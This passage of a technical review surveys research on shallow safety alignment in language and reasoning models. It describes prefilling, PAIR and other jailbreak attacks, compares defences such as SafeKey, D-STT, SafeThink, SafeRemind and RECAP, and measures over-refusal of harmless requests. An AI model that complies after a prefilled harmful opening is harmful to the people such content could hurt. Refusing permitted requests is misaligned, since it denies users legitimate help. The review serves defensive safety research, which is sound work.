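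The sentence can also reappear. In the 8B model, it occurred 0.22 times per maths problem, 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and more than eight times per request under PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model returning to safe reasoning when it encounters danger. This could explain the resistance to prefilling, since a model that has lost its trained opening could still write the sentence later. But they don't report how often the sentence appeared later in the prefilling test, or whether the output became safer afterwards. PAIR still succeeded 26.3% of the time, so the repetitions didn't reliably stop the attack.

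There is some direct evidence for acting early. With no training at all, a safety sentence at the start of the trace gave StrongREJECT scores 30.4 points lower in the 7B model, and 18.1 points lower in the 8B model, than a similar sentence at the end. By the end of a trace, a model may already have worked out the harmful answer. (The wording was also slightly different.)

Negative preference optimisation, an older method that lowers the probability of complete harmful outputs, including their reasoning, did almost as well as SafePath under prefilling. On the 8B model, it reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to 9.0%, against SafePath's 8.6%. Under PAIR, however, it failed 91.3% of the time, so a model that resists a replaced opening can evidently still comply with a disguised request.

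### The sentence after the restatement

A distilled DeepSeek model usually starts its trace by restating the request. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the next sentence, which they call the key sentence, tends to indicate whether the response will be safe. The response is usually safe if this sentence expresses concern and usually harmful if it starts planning an answer. They checked 30 responses that the 8B model gave to harmful requests. All 30 began with a restatement, and 86.7% had a key sentence that indicated the outcome.

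They suspected that models often recognise the harm in their own restatement and then fail to act on it. They took 148 restatements from successful attacks on a fine-tuned 8B model and asked that model to judge whether the original request was safe from the restatement alone. It correctly judged the request unsafe 80.4% of the time. But the test included no restatements of harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

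SafeKey builds on ordinary fine-tuning with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with safe reasoning and 915 harmless ones. After 60% of the training, it adds two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual loss on the example responses. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}$, two linear heads predict whether the request is safe, one from activations averaged over the request and the restatement, and the other from the restatement only. As in PreSafe, the heads exist only during training. For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$, the researchers hide the request, so the model must write the key sentence using only its restatement.

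The prefilling test supplied the first 20 tokens of harmful responses that the untrained 8B model had written. An output counted as harmful only if GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave it the top score of 5.

| Model | Harmful after prefilling: untrained → STAR-1 → SafeKey | Over-refusal on XSTest: untrained → STAR-1 → SafeKey |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 66.1% → 29.8% → 16.5% | 5.6% → 22.8% → 29.6% |
| 8B | 70.2% → 24.0% → 12.4% | 3.2% → 17.4% → 21.8% |
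| 14B | 48.8% → 18.2% → 7.4% | 2.6% → 12.6% → 16.8% |

(XSTest consists of harmless requests that look risky. The over-refusal figures are 100 minus the paper's non-refusal score.)

Ordinary fine-tuning on whole safe responses greatly reduced harmfulness, and SafeKey roughly halved what remained. Nearly all of that further reduction came from the heads. In the 7B model, harmfulness after prefilling was 15.7% with the heads alone, 28.9% with the masking loss alone, and 16.5% with both.

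However, the 20 prefilled tokens may have ended before the key sentence. Zhou and colleagues use "response" for the model's whole output, and the responses they inspected all began by restating the request. If the prefilled tokens came from the start of such a response, they would mostly have contained a restatement too. SafeKey's model would then still have written its own key sentence, where training had strengthened its safety judgment. Prefilling a harmful key sentence would be a much harder test.

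The test also measures recovery in an unusual way for the 8B model without safety training, because that model generated the 20 prefilled tokens itself, on prompts where it had given a harmful response. It gave a harmful response again in 70.2% of cases, so it sometimes recovered from the prefill.

Zhou and colleagues also plotted KL divergence from the untrained model along its own harmful responses. SafeKey's divergence was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning at every position up to the 50th token. A restatement and a key sentence can easily fill 50 tokens, so the curve mostly covers the stretch that SafeKey targets. The higher divergence therefore doesn't establish deeper alignment, because it doesn't show what the model would do several hundred tokens into a harmful trace.

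When the researchers trained one of the heads on activations from the entire output instead of only the request and restatement, safety was worse than in any other version they tried, which supports the focus on early text.

### An explicit decision before the reply

In *ShallowDefend*, the model states its safety judgment before replying, with one line about the user's intent and a label such as REFUSE or COMPLY. For Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model, these lines act as a very short reasoning trace. Qwen3-8B writes its normal reasoning trace first, so its judgment comes after the reasoning but before the reply.

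The method is for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. Training rewards only the model's final turn, when the attack reaches its goal. With a reward that checks the label, the average share of safe replies on five test sets rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3. Some of this gain came from the written format, since instructing the untrained models to use it raised the average to 66.3% for Llama and 71.8% for Qwen3.

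Over-refusal also rose on XSB, another set of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen3. The paper calls the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to accept when both models refuse more than half of these requests.

The paper's claim to have removed the single point of attack rests partly on its hump-shaped KL curve, which is less informative than it looks. The researchers computed the curve on plain replies from the base model, which contain neither an assessment nor a decision, and marked where the decision falls in the trained model's own output. The hump therefore shows that the two models' predictions differ at about that point, but not how the trained model's predictions change after it has made a decision. The later convergence could mean that the trained model is no longer following the format and is continuing the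 reply in front of it.

An ablation also gives some reason to doubt the claim. Removing the decision line, a single short label, did more damage than any other change the researchers tried, even though the assessment, the reward and the data stayed the same. Against attacks written by people, the resulting model was less safe than the model with no defence. Removing the assessment instead did much less damage, so most of the benefit depends on the label.

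However, the trained models gave safer replies even after a forced COMPLY, so that label is not their only safeguard. They also almost never switched to COMPLY across 1,248 outputs per model, sampled at varied settings. When the untrained Llama model switched, about two thirds of its replies were harmful. These tests used direct AdvBench requests, though, which are much easier to judge than a harmful request spread over a conversation.

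The claim is therefore reasonable when an attacker can write only the user's messages, which is the threat the paper sets out to address. It doesn't hold when someone runs an open-weight copy of the model, because they can write harmful text after the decision, where the protection is weaker.

In one ablation, the researchers trained the model only on the tokens up to the decision, and the defence became more robust, with somewhat more over-refusal. But they ran the forced-decision tests on models also trained on the reply tokens. Running those tests on the decision-only model could help explain why the replies became safer. If it also stayed safe after a forced COMPLY, learning to judge the request must have changed how the model replies.

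### Over-refusal in an independent comparison

Each of these papers compares its own method with others and usually reports that its own performs better. Ri and colleagues trained their four reasoning models with several existing defences, then measured how often the models complied with their harmful prompts and how often they refused 2,885 harmless ones. They included SafeKey and STAR-1 but not PreSafe, and tested SafePath only as a sentence added during generation.

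Adding the two error rates in their results gives a rough measure of how well each model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. A model that refused at random would total 100% however often it refused, and a lower total is better.

| Model | Untrained | STAR-1 | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 + 6.0 = 92.9% | 41.0 + 45.5 = 86.5% | 56.3 + 28.0 = 84.3% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 + 38.5 = 85.8% | 35.8 + 45.3 = 81.1% | 52.7 + 33.5 = 86.2% |
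| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 + 44.9 = 71.4% | 71.7 + 14.8 = 86.5% | 71.0 + 19.4 = 90.4% |

(The first number in each sum is harmful compliance and the second is over-refusal.)

Ri and colleagues conclude that such defences mostly trade one error for the other. On Qwen3-8B, SafeKey reduced harmful compliance by 30.6 percentage points but increased over-refusal by 22.0, so about 70% of the apparent gain came from trading one error for the other, though there was some real improvement. On GPT-OSS-20B, which already had extensive safety training, both methods nearly tripled harmful compliance, probably because the examples overwrote some of what the model had learned before.

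The poor results on GPT-OSS-20B may be partly due to a lack of tuning. Ri and colleagues kept each method's published settings for every model, but *ShallowDefend* reports that four rival methods didn't work on Qwen3-8B until its researchers changed the settings or the training data.

In the same comparison, the probe on the first token of the trace became worse at predicting refusal after training with STAR-1 or SafeKey, with its AUROC falling by 0.11 on average, even though SafeKey's heads are meant to strengthen the early safety signal. The outcome may now depend more on the key sentence, which comes after the restatement. Training on reasoning from another source may also have made the models less consistent, and so harder to predict from any point. STAR-1 has no heads but gave a similar result, which suggests that the shared training data matters more than SafeKey's additions.

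ThinkSafe, which trains a model on safe reasoning the model generated itself, left the early signal intact. Its totals were 75.5% on Qwen3-8B, 81.6% on Phi-4-Reasoning and 71.1% on GPT-OSS-20B, the last almost unchanged from the untrained model. A model can therefore discriminate relatively well even when its outcome is predictable early, and making the outcome less predictable is not an improvement in itself.

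### Why early training can help after a bad opening

SafePath, SafeKey and *ShallowDefend* each made models more resistant to at least one kind of replaced opening, although none of them trained on replaced openings. Direct-refusal training made models less resistant. The difference may depend on where the model stores its safety judgment.

In these models, the activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Replacing the opening of the output therefore can't change the activations on the request, and the model can still use them when generating every later token. If training strengthens the signal of harm in those activations, a prefill doesn't remove it. An attacker can remove a judgment that exists only as a sentence in the output by replacing that sentence.

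SafeKey's ablation fits this explanation. The heads, which act directly on activations, accounted for most of the extra resistance, and the loss on the key sentence's wording added little. The fit is imperfect because the heads also use the restatement, which a prefill can alter.

A model can carry a strong signal that a request is harmful and still not use it to refuse. Hu and colleagues could detect harmful requests almost perfectly from the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, yet the model often complies with such requests after five prefilled tokens. Training that places the safety judgment early must somehow also make later text more responsive to the signal. This could be a by-product of all positions sharing weights, but none of the experiments traces the connection.

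Another possible explanation is that the models have become more inclined to refuse in general, including after a bad opening. SafeKey's prefilling results improved as over-refusal rose, and over-refusal also rose with *ShallowDefend*. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing models with equal over-refusal rates.

Direct-refusal training may fail because it discourages the reasoning a model needs to notice a bad start and recover from it. After this training, the 7B model took 342 seconds on average to complete a set of maths or science problems, down from 1,529 seconds, and its accuracy fell. SafePath uses at most 100 training steps, compared with 10,000 for direct refusal, and leaves the model's reasoning largely unchanged.

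PreSafe's behavior is hard to predict because it teaches immediate refusal, which made things worse in SafePath's tests, but also trains the activations on the request, which seems to have helped in SafeKey's. Chen and colleagues have already trained the 7B model with and without the auxiliary head. Starting both versions' traces with the same harmful sentences would show whether PreSafe's safety judgment still works when its usual opening is replaced, and whether the head is the reason.

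## Interventions during generation

Training a model to make a safety judgment earlier also changes the model in other ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of position. Researchers can instead leave the weights unchanged and add a reminder or a check during generation. They can insert it at the first token, partway through the reasoning trace, or just before the answer, and see how much the position matters.

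### Forcing the first token

The simplest intervention takes advantage of shallow safety alignment. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, found that when Llama-2-7B-Chat refused AdvBench requests, its first token was always "I". Their defence, D-STT, starts every reply with a token that the model uses to open refusals. To find these tokens, the researchers collected two refusals to each of 36 harmful requests and counted how often each token came first. D-STT samples the first token in proportion to these counts and lets the model write the rest. The token was always "I" for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and newer commercial models such as GPT-5.1.

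Forcing a reply to start with "I" mainly rules out "Sure". The model can still comply, since "I'd be happy to help" also starts with "I", so whether it refuses depends on the next few tokens. This may be why over-refusal on XSTest rose by at most two percentage points in three of the four models tested, although it rose from 12.0% to 20.8% in Gemma. The rated quality of Llama 2's ordinary replies fell by about 1.5% with one forced token, 11% with two and 24% with four, while safety improved only slightly.

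On Vicuna-7B, another chat model, D-STT cut the success rate of an automated search for adversarial text from 98% to 0%, and PAIR's from 88% to 6%. It was less effective against ReNeLLM, which rewrites a request and nests it inside another task, cutting that attack's success rate from 100% to 46%. Forcing the opening probably helps most when the model can recognise the harm but the attack has steered it away from its usual refusal.

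Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and searches for text that makes "am happy to help" follow the forced "I". None of 20 attempts worked. In one example, Llama 2 wrote "I'm happy to help!" and then refused. However, the researchers ran the search only on Llama 2 and reused its results on the other models, so the test is weaker evidence for those models.

In the two-quantity model, D-STT raises the probability of a sound opening ($a$) but does not train the language model to recover ($r$). It does not protect against someone who can prefill the reply, because that person chooses the first token.

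Reasoning models respond to forced openings too. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, made distilled DeepSeek models start their traces with safety-related text. With a single token, such as "Safety", attack success on StrongREJECT fell from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. SafePath's full eight-token sentence reduced it slightly less, to 24.6% and 10.5%.

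They attribute the original weakness to a collapse of the refusal signal at the first generated token. To measure this, they took directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat models in the same families and tracked how strongly the reasoning models' activations aligned with those directions. The signal was similar in both kinds of model while the models read a harmful request, then dropped in the reasoning models as generation began.

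The drop may simply reflect the different words the two kinds of model start with. At that point a chat model is about to write "I cannot", while a reasoning model is about to write "Okay" or "Alright". Yang and colleagues found these words at the start of most traces, even those that ended in refusal. The size of the drop also predicts safety poorly. On their normalised measure, the gap between the two kinds of model widened by 189% for the 8B model and only 20% for the 7B model, yet the 7B model complied more often.

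Yang and colleagues then replaced the forced word with a single artificial token, which they trained while keeping the model's weights fixed and placed just before the trace. Attack success in the 8B model fell to 2.2%. A token trained with the same settings but placed in front of the user's request gave 41.9%, slightly worse than no token at all. Because it made things worse, this second token may simply not have learned its task, and different training settings might have suited it better. The gap is therefore weaker evidence for the importance of position than it first appears.

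The learned token also increased over-refusal on XSTest, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model. Disguised requests from WildJailbreak still succeeded about a quarter of the time.

### After the model restates the request

A reminder at the first token comes before the model has written anything about the request. *ReasoningGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds the reminder slightly later. It looks for a token near the start of the trace that receives unusually high attention from the tokens after it, which tends to mark the point where the model stops restating the request and starts working on it. It inserts a question at that point about whether the model should answer at all, then samples several continuations and keeps the one that attends most to the inserted text.

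Each cell in the table has two scores, apparently one for the reasoning trace and one for the final answer. The model is the 8B distilled DeepSeek model.

| Position of the phrase | Harmful outputs, AdvBench | F1 on XSTest (higher means less over-refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trace | 0% / 4% | 0.37 / 0.56 |
| After the first sentence | 6% / 4% | 0.95 / 0.84 |
| Point chosen from attention | 2% / 2% | 0.89 / 0.81 |

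Adding the phrase after the first sentence instead of at the start greatly reduced over-refusal and only slightly reduced safety on these plain requests. On SorryBench, a broader set of unsafe requests, this delay worked noticeably worse than starting with the phrase, but adding the phrase at the attention-based point worked at least as well as starting with it. The attention window covers at most 25 tokens, so the attention-based point is usually early too. The best place for a reminder may be just after the model has interpreted the user's request, which is also where SafeKey concentrates its training.

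### Steering the first few steps

SafeThink waits for evidence of a problem before it intervenes. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, developed it for multimodal reasoning models, which take images as well as text. It works as follows:

1. The model proposes the next step $z_t$ of its reasoning trace.
2. Llama-Guard-3, a separate safety classifier, scores the request and the trace up to and including that step. The score $r_t$ runs from −1 to 1.
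3. If $r_t\ge\tau$, with the threshold $\tau$ normally set to 0, the step stays.
4. If $r_t<\tau$, SafeThink rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again.

To choose the phrase, the researchers showed GPT-4 harmful traces and asked for short corrections. They then tested how often each correction led to a safe next step and how far it shifted the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence. "Wait, think again" didn't raise the score above the threshold, but phrases that mentioned safety did, so the phrase apparently needs to specify what the model should reconsider.

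Resampling without the phrase didn't work either. On Hades, a set of harmful requests conveyed partly through images, the best of 20 proposed steps scored below the threshold. With the phrase, two proposals were enough to cross it. The models could reason safely about these requests but almost never did so without the phrase.

In the most relevant experiment, SafeThink could steer only the first $m$ steps, and the model then finished the trace and answer by itself. In three pairings of a model with a set of attacks, attack success fell steeply as $m$ rose from 0 and levelled off by $m=3$, often by $m=2$. Steering the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the whole output safer.

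With the full method, attack success on Hades fell from 69.07% to 5.65% for R1-Onevision, a 7B model. An attack counted as successful if even one of three attempts produced harmful content in either the trace or the answer. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of maths problems with images, went from 65.20% to 65.00%.

These results show that early steering can be sufficient, but not that steering has to be early. Ghosal and colleagues didn't report results for steering that began only after the first few steps. The levelling off after step 3 could mean that little harm remained to correct.

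SafeThink's "recovery" is easier than recovery from a prefill because the method deletes the flagged step. The model continues from earlier text that passed the check, plus a reminder, rather than from the harmful text itself. Because Llama-Guard-3 makes the safety judgment, the experiment shows that these models respond to a warning but doesn't show that they would detect the danger without one.

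MathVista is also a limited test of side effects, since maths problems are unlikely to trigger a safety classifier. Even so, raising the threshold to 0.3 caused enough false alarms to cut R1-Onevision's accuracy to 61.4%. The main results don't include an over-refusal rate for harmless requests that look dangerous, where false alarms should be most common.

### Reminders when the model seems certain

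SafeRemind uses the model's own uncertainty to decide when to intervene. Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Whenever the model finishes a line of its trace, SafeRemind calculates the entropy $H$ and, if it is below 0.5, inserts a sentence prompting the model to reconsider whether the request is safe. With two possible tokens and natural logarithms, an entropy of 0.5 corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. By default, SafeRemind inserts only one reminder per trace.

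Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model is committing to a decision. Their evidence is that entropy averaged 1.30 before sentences in which the model questioned itself and about 1.47 before other kinds of sentences. They argue that models naturally correct themselves when they have become too certain, so a reminder should also help at that point.

Entropy at the end of a line measures certainty about the next token, which may just be the next number in a list. A model can assign high probability to "Wait" as its next word while compliance and refusal both remain possible. Inferring from low entropy that the outcome is settled therefore goes well beyond the data. Resampling full continuations from low-entropy and high-entropy points would show whether the outcome is more settled at the low-entropy points.

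The comparison of positions is useful whether or not this interpretation is right. It uses the 7B distilled DeepSeek model, with harmful replies measured on JailbreakBench:

| Position of the reminder | Harmful replies | Over-refusal, XSTest | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 4.4% | 88.4% |
| In the prompt | 14.0% | 29.2% | 63.2% |
| Always in the trace | 0.0% | 31.6% | 79.6% |
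| In the answer | 1.0% | 23.6% | 74.4% |
| In the trace, at low entropy | 10.0% | 19.2% | 86.2% |

(The first column is 100 minus the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe.)

A reminder in the answer worked almost as well as one in the trace, so the model could still refuse after it had finished reasoning, whatever the trace contained. Jeung and colleagues found that reminders helped much more at the start of the trace than at the end. The wording may explain some of the difference, since Kim and colleagues use explicit questions about safety, which may be harder for the model to ignore than a general remark. They also don't score the trace.

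SafeRemind's timing was less safe than always placing a reminder in the trace, but it preserved more of the model's usefulness, perhaps partly because it intervened less often. Allowing four reminders instead of one raised the share of safe replies to 97.0% and over-refusal to 24.4%, so the frequency of reminders also affects the balance between safety and usefulness.

When the model wrote its own reminder, 68.0% of replies were safe, compared with 90.0% with the fixed phrases. Kim and colleagues found that the model's reminders were often ambiguous because the harmful request had influenced them. A late check may therefore fail if the model has to write the reminder as well as respond to it.

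### Judging text already written

*Any-Depth Alignment* tests intervening much later in a reply. When a request in chat training is harmful, a refusal usually follows the assistant-turn markers, so the model learns to judge the request there. The method can insert the same markers again at any point in a reply. This returns the model to the start of a turn, where shallow safety alignment is strongest, with its own partial reply as additional evidence.

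There are two versions. The first pauses periodically, for example every 100 tokens, inserts the markers in a copy of the conversation and generates up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the user gets the refusal and generation stops. Otherwise, the system discards the copy and continues the original reply. The second version applies a linear probe to the activations at one of the inserted markers instead of generating extra tokens, and stops the reply if the probe detects harm.

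Activations at the markers distinguish harmful from harmless conversations more clearly as the reply grows. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activations for the two kinds of conversation overlapped when the markers came straight after the request, but separated well when the markers came later in the reply. Activations at the last ordinary token became less separable as the reply grew. Across model families, probes on the markers reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations sampled throughout the first 500 tokens.

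A later safety judgment is likely to be more accurate because the model has more evidence by then. Before the reply, it has only the request, which may be disguised, but after 200 tokens of instructions for making a weapon, the harm is obvious. This is a reason to keep a later check even if the early one is good.

The next table shows refusals by Gemma-2-9B-IT after the researchers had supplied 500 tokens of a harmful reply:

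| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | XSTest, false alarms or refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Training to refuse partway through | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its reply is harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Markers, then a short continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Markers, then a probe | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

(The last three XSTest figures seem to count only alarms raised by the check, so they don't include refusals the model would have made anyway.)

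The model almost never stopped by itself, but it nearly always identified the harm when prompted. So the information needed for a safety judgment was still available 500 tokens into a harmful reply, but the model wasn't using it. The probe remained close to 100% with openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 had refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 harmful tokens, but when the researchers reinserted the markers, it refused more than 95% of the time after 500.

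A distilled DeepSeek reasoning model showed a wider gap between recognising harm and refusing. Reinserting the markers often failed to produce a refusal, even though the probe still detected nearly all the harmful replies. A fresh opening can restore a refusal only if the model has learned to refuse at that point.

Some of the probe's near-perfect accuracy may come from recognising one model's style. According to the paper's appendix, a jailbroken GPT model wrote both the probe's harmful training examples and the long harmful openings in the test. But the probe also worked on replies that the tested models wrote themselves under attack, so style can't explain the whole result. Averaged over four attacks, the success rate against Gemma fell from above 50% to 2%.

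### An independent comparison of positions

Ri and colleagues tested three kinds of reminder on the same four reasoning models. SafePath's untrained variant puts the safety sentence at the start of the trace, PSR adds self-reflection at regular intervals, and SafeRemind adds its reminder when entropy is low. As before, each sum is the harmful compliance rate plus the over-refusal rate, and refusing at random would give a sum of 100%.

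| Model | No reminder | Start of the trace | Regular intervals | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 + 6.0 = 92.9% | 68.2 + 13.5 = 81.7% | 86.9 + 6.1 = 93.0% | 80.8 + 11.0 = 91.8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 + 21.2 = 91.8% | 30.7 + 49.1 = 79.8% | 38.0 + 43.5 = 81.5% | 32.5 + 44.9 = 77.4% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 + 38.5 = 85.8% | 31.9 + 71.9 = 103.8% | 32.7 + 70.6 = 103.3% | 33.3 + 70.4 = 103.7% |
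| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 + 44.9 = 71.4% | 22.5 + 48.8 = 71.3% | 29.8 + 42.7 = 72.5% | 21.3 + 49.2 = 70.5% |

The choice of model mattered more than the position of the reminder. Only Qwen3-8B clearly did best with a reminder at the start. Reminders in all three positions helped Olmo by similar amounts and made Phi-4-Reasoning slightly worse than refusing at random. On GPT-OSS-20B, they made almost no difference to the total. The gains reported in the methods' own papers look much larger partly because they come from other models and easier requests.

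Reminders also usually reduced the number of times a trace changed stance. In Phi-4-Reasoning, changes that significantly affected the answer fell from 0.14 per trace to between 0.01 and 0.05. One exception was SafeRemind on GPT-OSS-20B, where such changes rose from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace. Ri and colleagues interpret the reductions as a sign that reminders suppress what little deliberation there was. That may be right, but stance changes may also be rarer because the model has already settled on refusal after reading the warning.

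### Computation and control

Computation is a fairly minor obstacle for both early and late interventions. D-STT adds about 2% to generation time and ReasoningGuard about 9%. SafeThink took 8.02 seconds per request on R1-Onevision, compared with 7.62 without it, but it needs a second model to score each step. The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* takes about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the reply is, because it reuses the model's existing calculations. A separate safety model that rereads the whole text takes nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens.

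When a service shows text as the model writes it, the user may see some harmful content before a late check stops the output. Checking more often reduces this exposure but creates more chances for a false alarm.

The position of a check also determines which attackers it can stop. If a company lets callers prefill replies, the callers can bypass a forced first token, but a probe later in the reply still works because it runs on the company's servers. Someone running an open-weight model can switch off both, so the ability to recover has to be in the model's weights.

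## Training experiments that teach recovery from a bad start

Developers can train a model to recover by giving it bad openings and rewarding it for correcting course, instead of relying on recovery as a side effect of methods like SafeKey and SafePath.

### Refusals in the middle of a harmful reply

In 2024, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on "safety recovery examples", each built from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text starts with the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and then switches to the refusal. In their illustration, the reply gives the first ingredient of a bomb and then switches to a refusal mid-sentence.

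They used 256 harmful requests. The original model wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy of it wrote the harmful answers. Half the time $k$ was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. To preserve the model's general quality, they mixed in everyday instructions $x'$ with the original model's own answers $y'$:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

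The first term covers only the refusal. If it also covered the harmful tokens, the model would learn to write them.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 harmful tokens supplied | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 harmful tokens supplied | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 harmful tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
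| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

(The last two rows are for HEx-PHI.)

The improvement is large given that training took only about 160 updates. Llama wrote the harmful text for training and GPT-3.5 wrote it for the prefilling test, so the improvement isn't just a reaction to one model's style. The insertion experiments showed that training on plain refusals alone wouldn't have been enough.

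The training lowered general quality slightly. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on everyday instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This comparison is a weak test of over-refusal because few everyday instructions look dangerous. The recovery examples teach the model to abandon harmful answers, but none teach it to abandon a mistaken refusal.

### Openings borrowed from other models

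A reasoning model has more room than a chat model to recover from a bad start, but it may not do so. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made models continue from the first 200 words of a reasoning trace that another model had written for the same request. They used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had GPT-4o judge whether each final answer was safe.

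| Model | Safe answers, own opening | Opening from the 1.5B model | Opening from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 14.01% | 13.31% | 51.12% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 35.94% | 20.77% | 63.58% |
| Distilled Llama, 8B | 57.83% | 45.05% | 71.24% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 67.75% | 47.59% | 69.33% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 72.20% | 35.14% | 74.44% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.21% | 76.68% | 84.35% |

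The 1.5B and 32B models barely changed when they continued from their own openings, so inserting text does little harm by itself. The harm depends on which model wrote the text. The 32B model was the safest of the distilled models, but its score fell by more than half when it continued from the 1.5B model's openings. The 1.5B model answered 14% of the requests safely, so some of its openings must have been sound, and the 32B model probably recovered from the bad ones even less often than the table suggests.

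Good openings help in the same way. The paper reports an average improvement of 91.7% from the 32B model's openings, but this figure averages relative changes, and the 1.5B model's nearly fourfold rise dominates it. The four smaller distilled models gained about 20 percentage points on average.

### Reinforcement learning from flawed openings

Peng and colleagues used this weakness in a training method called RECAP, which they first published in October 2025 and revised in August 2026. The training set has 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that a model might refuse, and 3,000 maths problems. For half of the harmful and harmless requests, the model has to continue from 500 words of flawed reasoning, while the maths problems always start normally.

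The flaw in the trace depends on whether the request is harmful. For a harmful request, a distilled 7B model wrote five traces, and the researchers kept one that a safety classifier labelled unsafe, or the one that looked least safe if none was. For harmless requests, they fine-tuned the same 7B model on refusals until it was far too cautious, then used its traces. A model that simply continues from these traces will comply with the harmful request or refuse the harmless one.

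The model in training writes 16 continuations of each prompt. Each gets a reward $R_i$ based only on its final answer: a safety score for harmful requests, a helpfulness score for harmless ones, or a correctness score for maths. The algorithm, a variant of GRPO called DAPO, converts each reward into an advantage relative to the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_{16})}$$

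For example, if four continuations recover and earn 1 while twelve fail and earn 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\ \sum_{t=t_0}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,0.8,\,1.28)\,\hat A_i\big)\right]$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of output $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. The clipping limits how far one update can move the model. Training starts at position $t_0$, which is the first token of a normal output or the first token after a supplied opening, and $N$ counts only the tokens from there on. The model is therefore rewarded or penalized for how it continues a bad opening, but not for the opening itself.

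Bad openings also leave more groups to train on, because DAPO discards a group if all 16 outputs do well. If a model answered each harmful request safely 97% of the time, about 61% of groups would be discarded for this reason. With bad openings that lowered the rate of safe answers to 79%, only about 2% would be. Supplying bad openings is therefore a practical way to address the shortage of them described in the sampling argument.

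### What RECAP changed

The fairest comparison is with ordinary DAPO on the same 5,000 prompts. Higher scores are better in every column, and the last column shows scores for helpful replies to harmless requests.

| Model and training | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, bad opening | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 57.83 | 45.05 | 24.40 | 90.40 |
| 8B, supervised fine-tuning | 73.48 | 57.51 | 71.60 | 80.00 |
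| 8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 96.81 | 79.23 | 72.90 | 78.00 |
| 8B, RECAP | 99.68 | 98.70 | 88.75 | 91.87 |
| 14B, untrained | 68.69 | 49.20 | 34.40 | 96.00 |
| 14B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.04 | 80.51 | 77.60 | 96.80 |
| 14B, RECAP | 99.04 | 98.08 | 91.65 | 96.80 |

The two trained 14B models have the same scores on plain requests and on XSTest, so a developer who ran only those tests would have no reason to prefer one over the other. But after a bad opening, one gives an unsafe answer about 19% of the time and the other about 2%. This is a real example of the problem illustrated earlier with made-up numbers in the two-quantity model.

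However, ordinary reinforcement learning also taught some recovery, even though it supplied no bad openings. It raised the 8B model's score after a bad opening from 45.05 to 79.23. Before this training, the model was unsafe on 42% of plain requests, so it presumably wrote many bad openings itself early in training and sometimes recovered from them. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce less shallow alignment when it starts from a model that still fails often.

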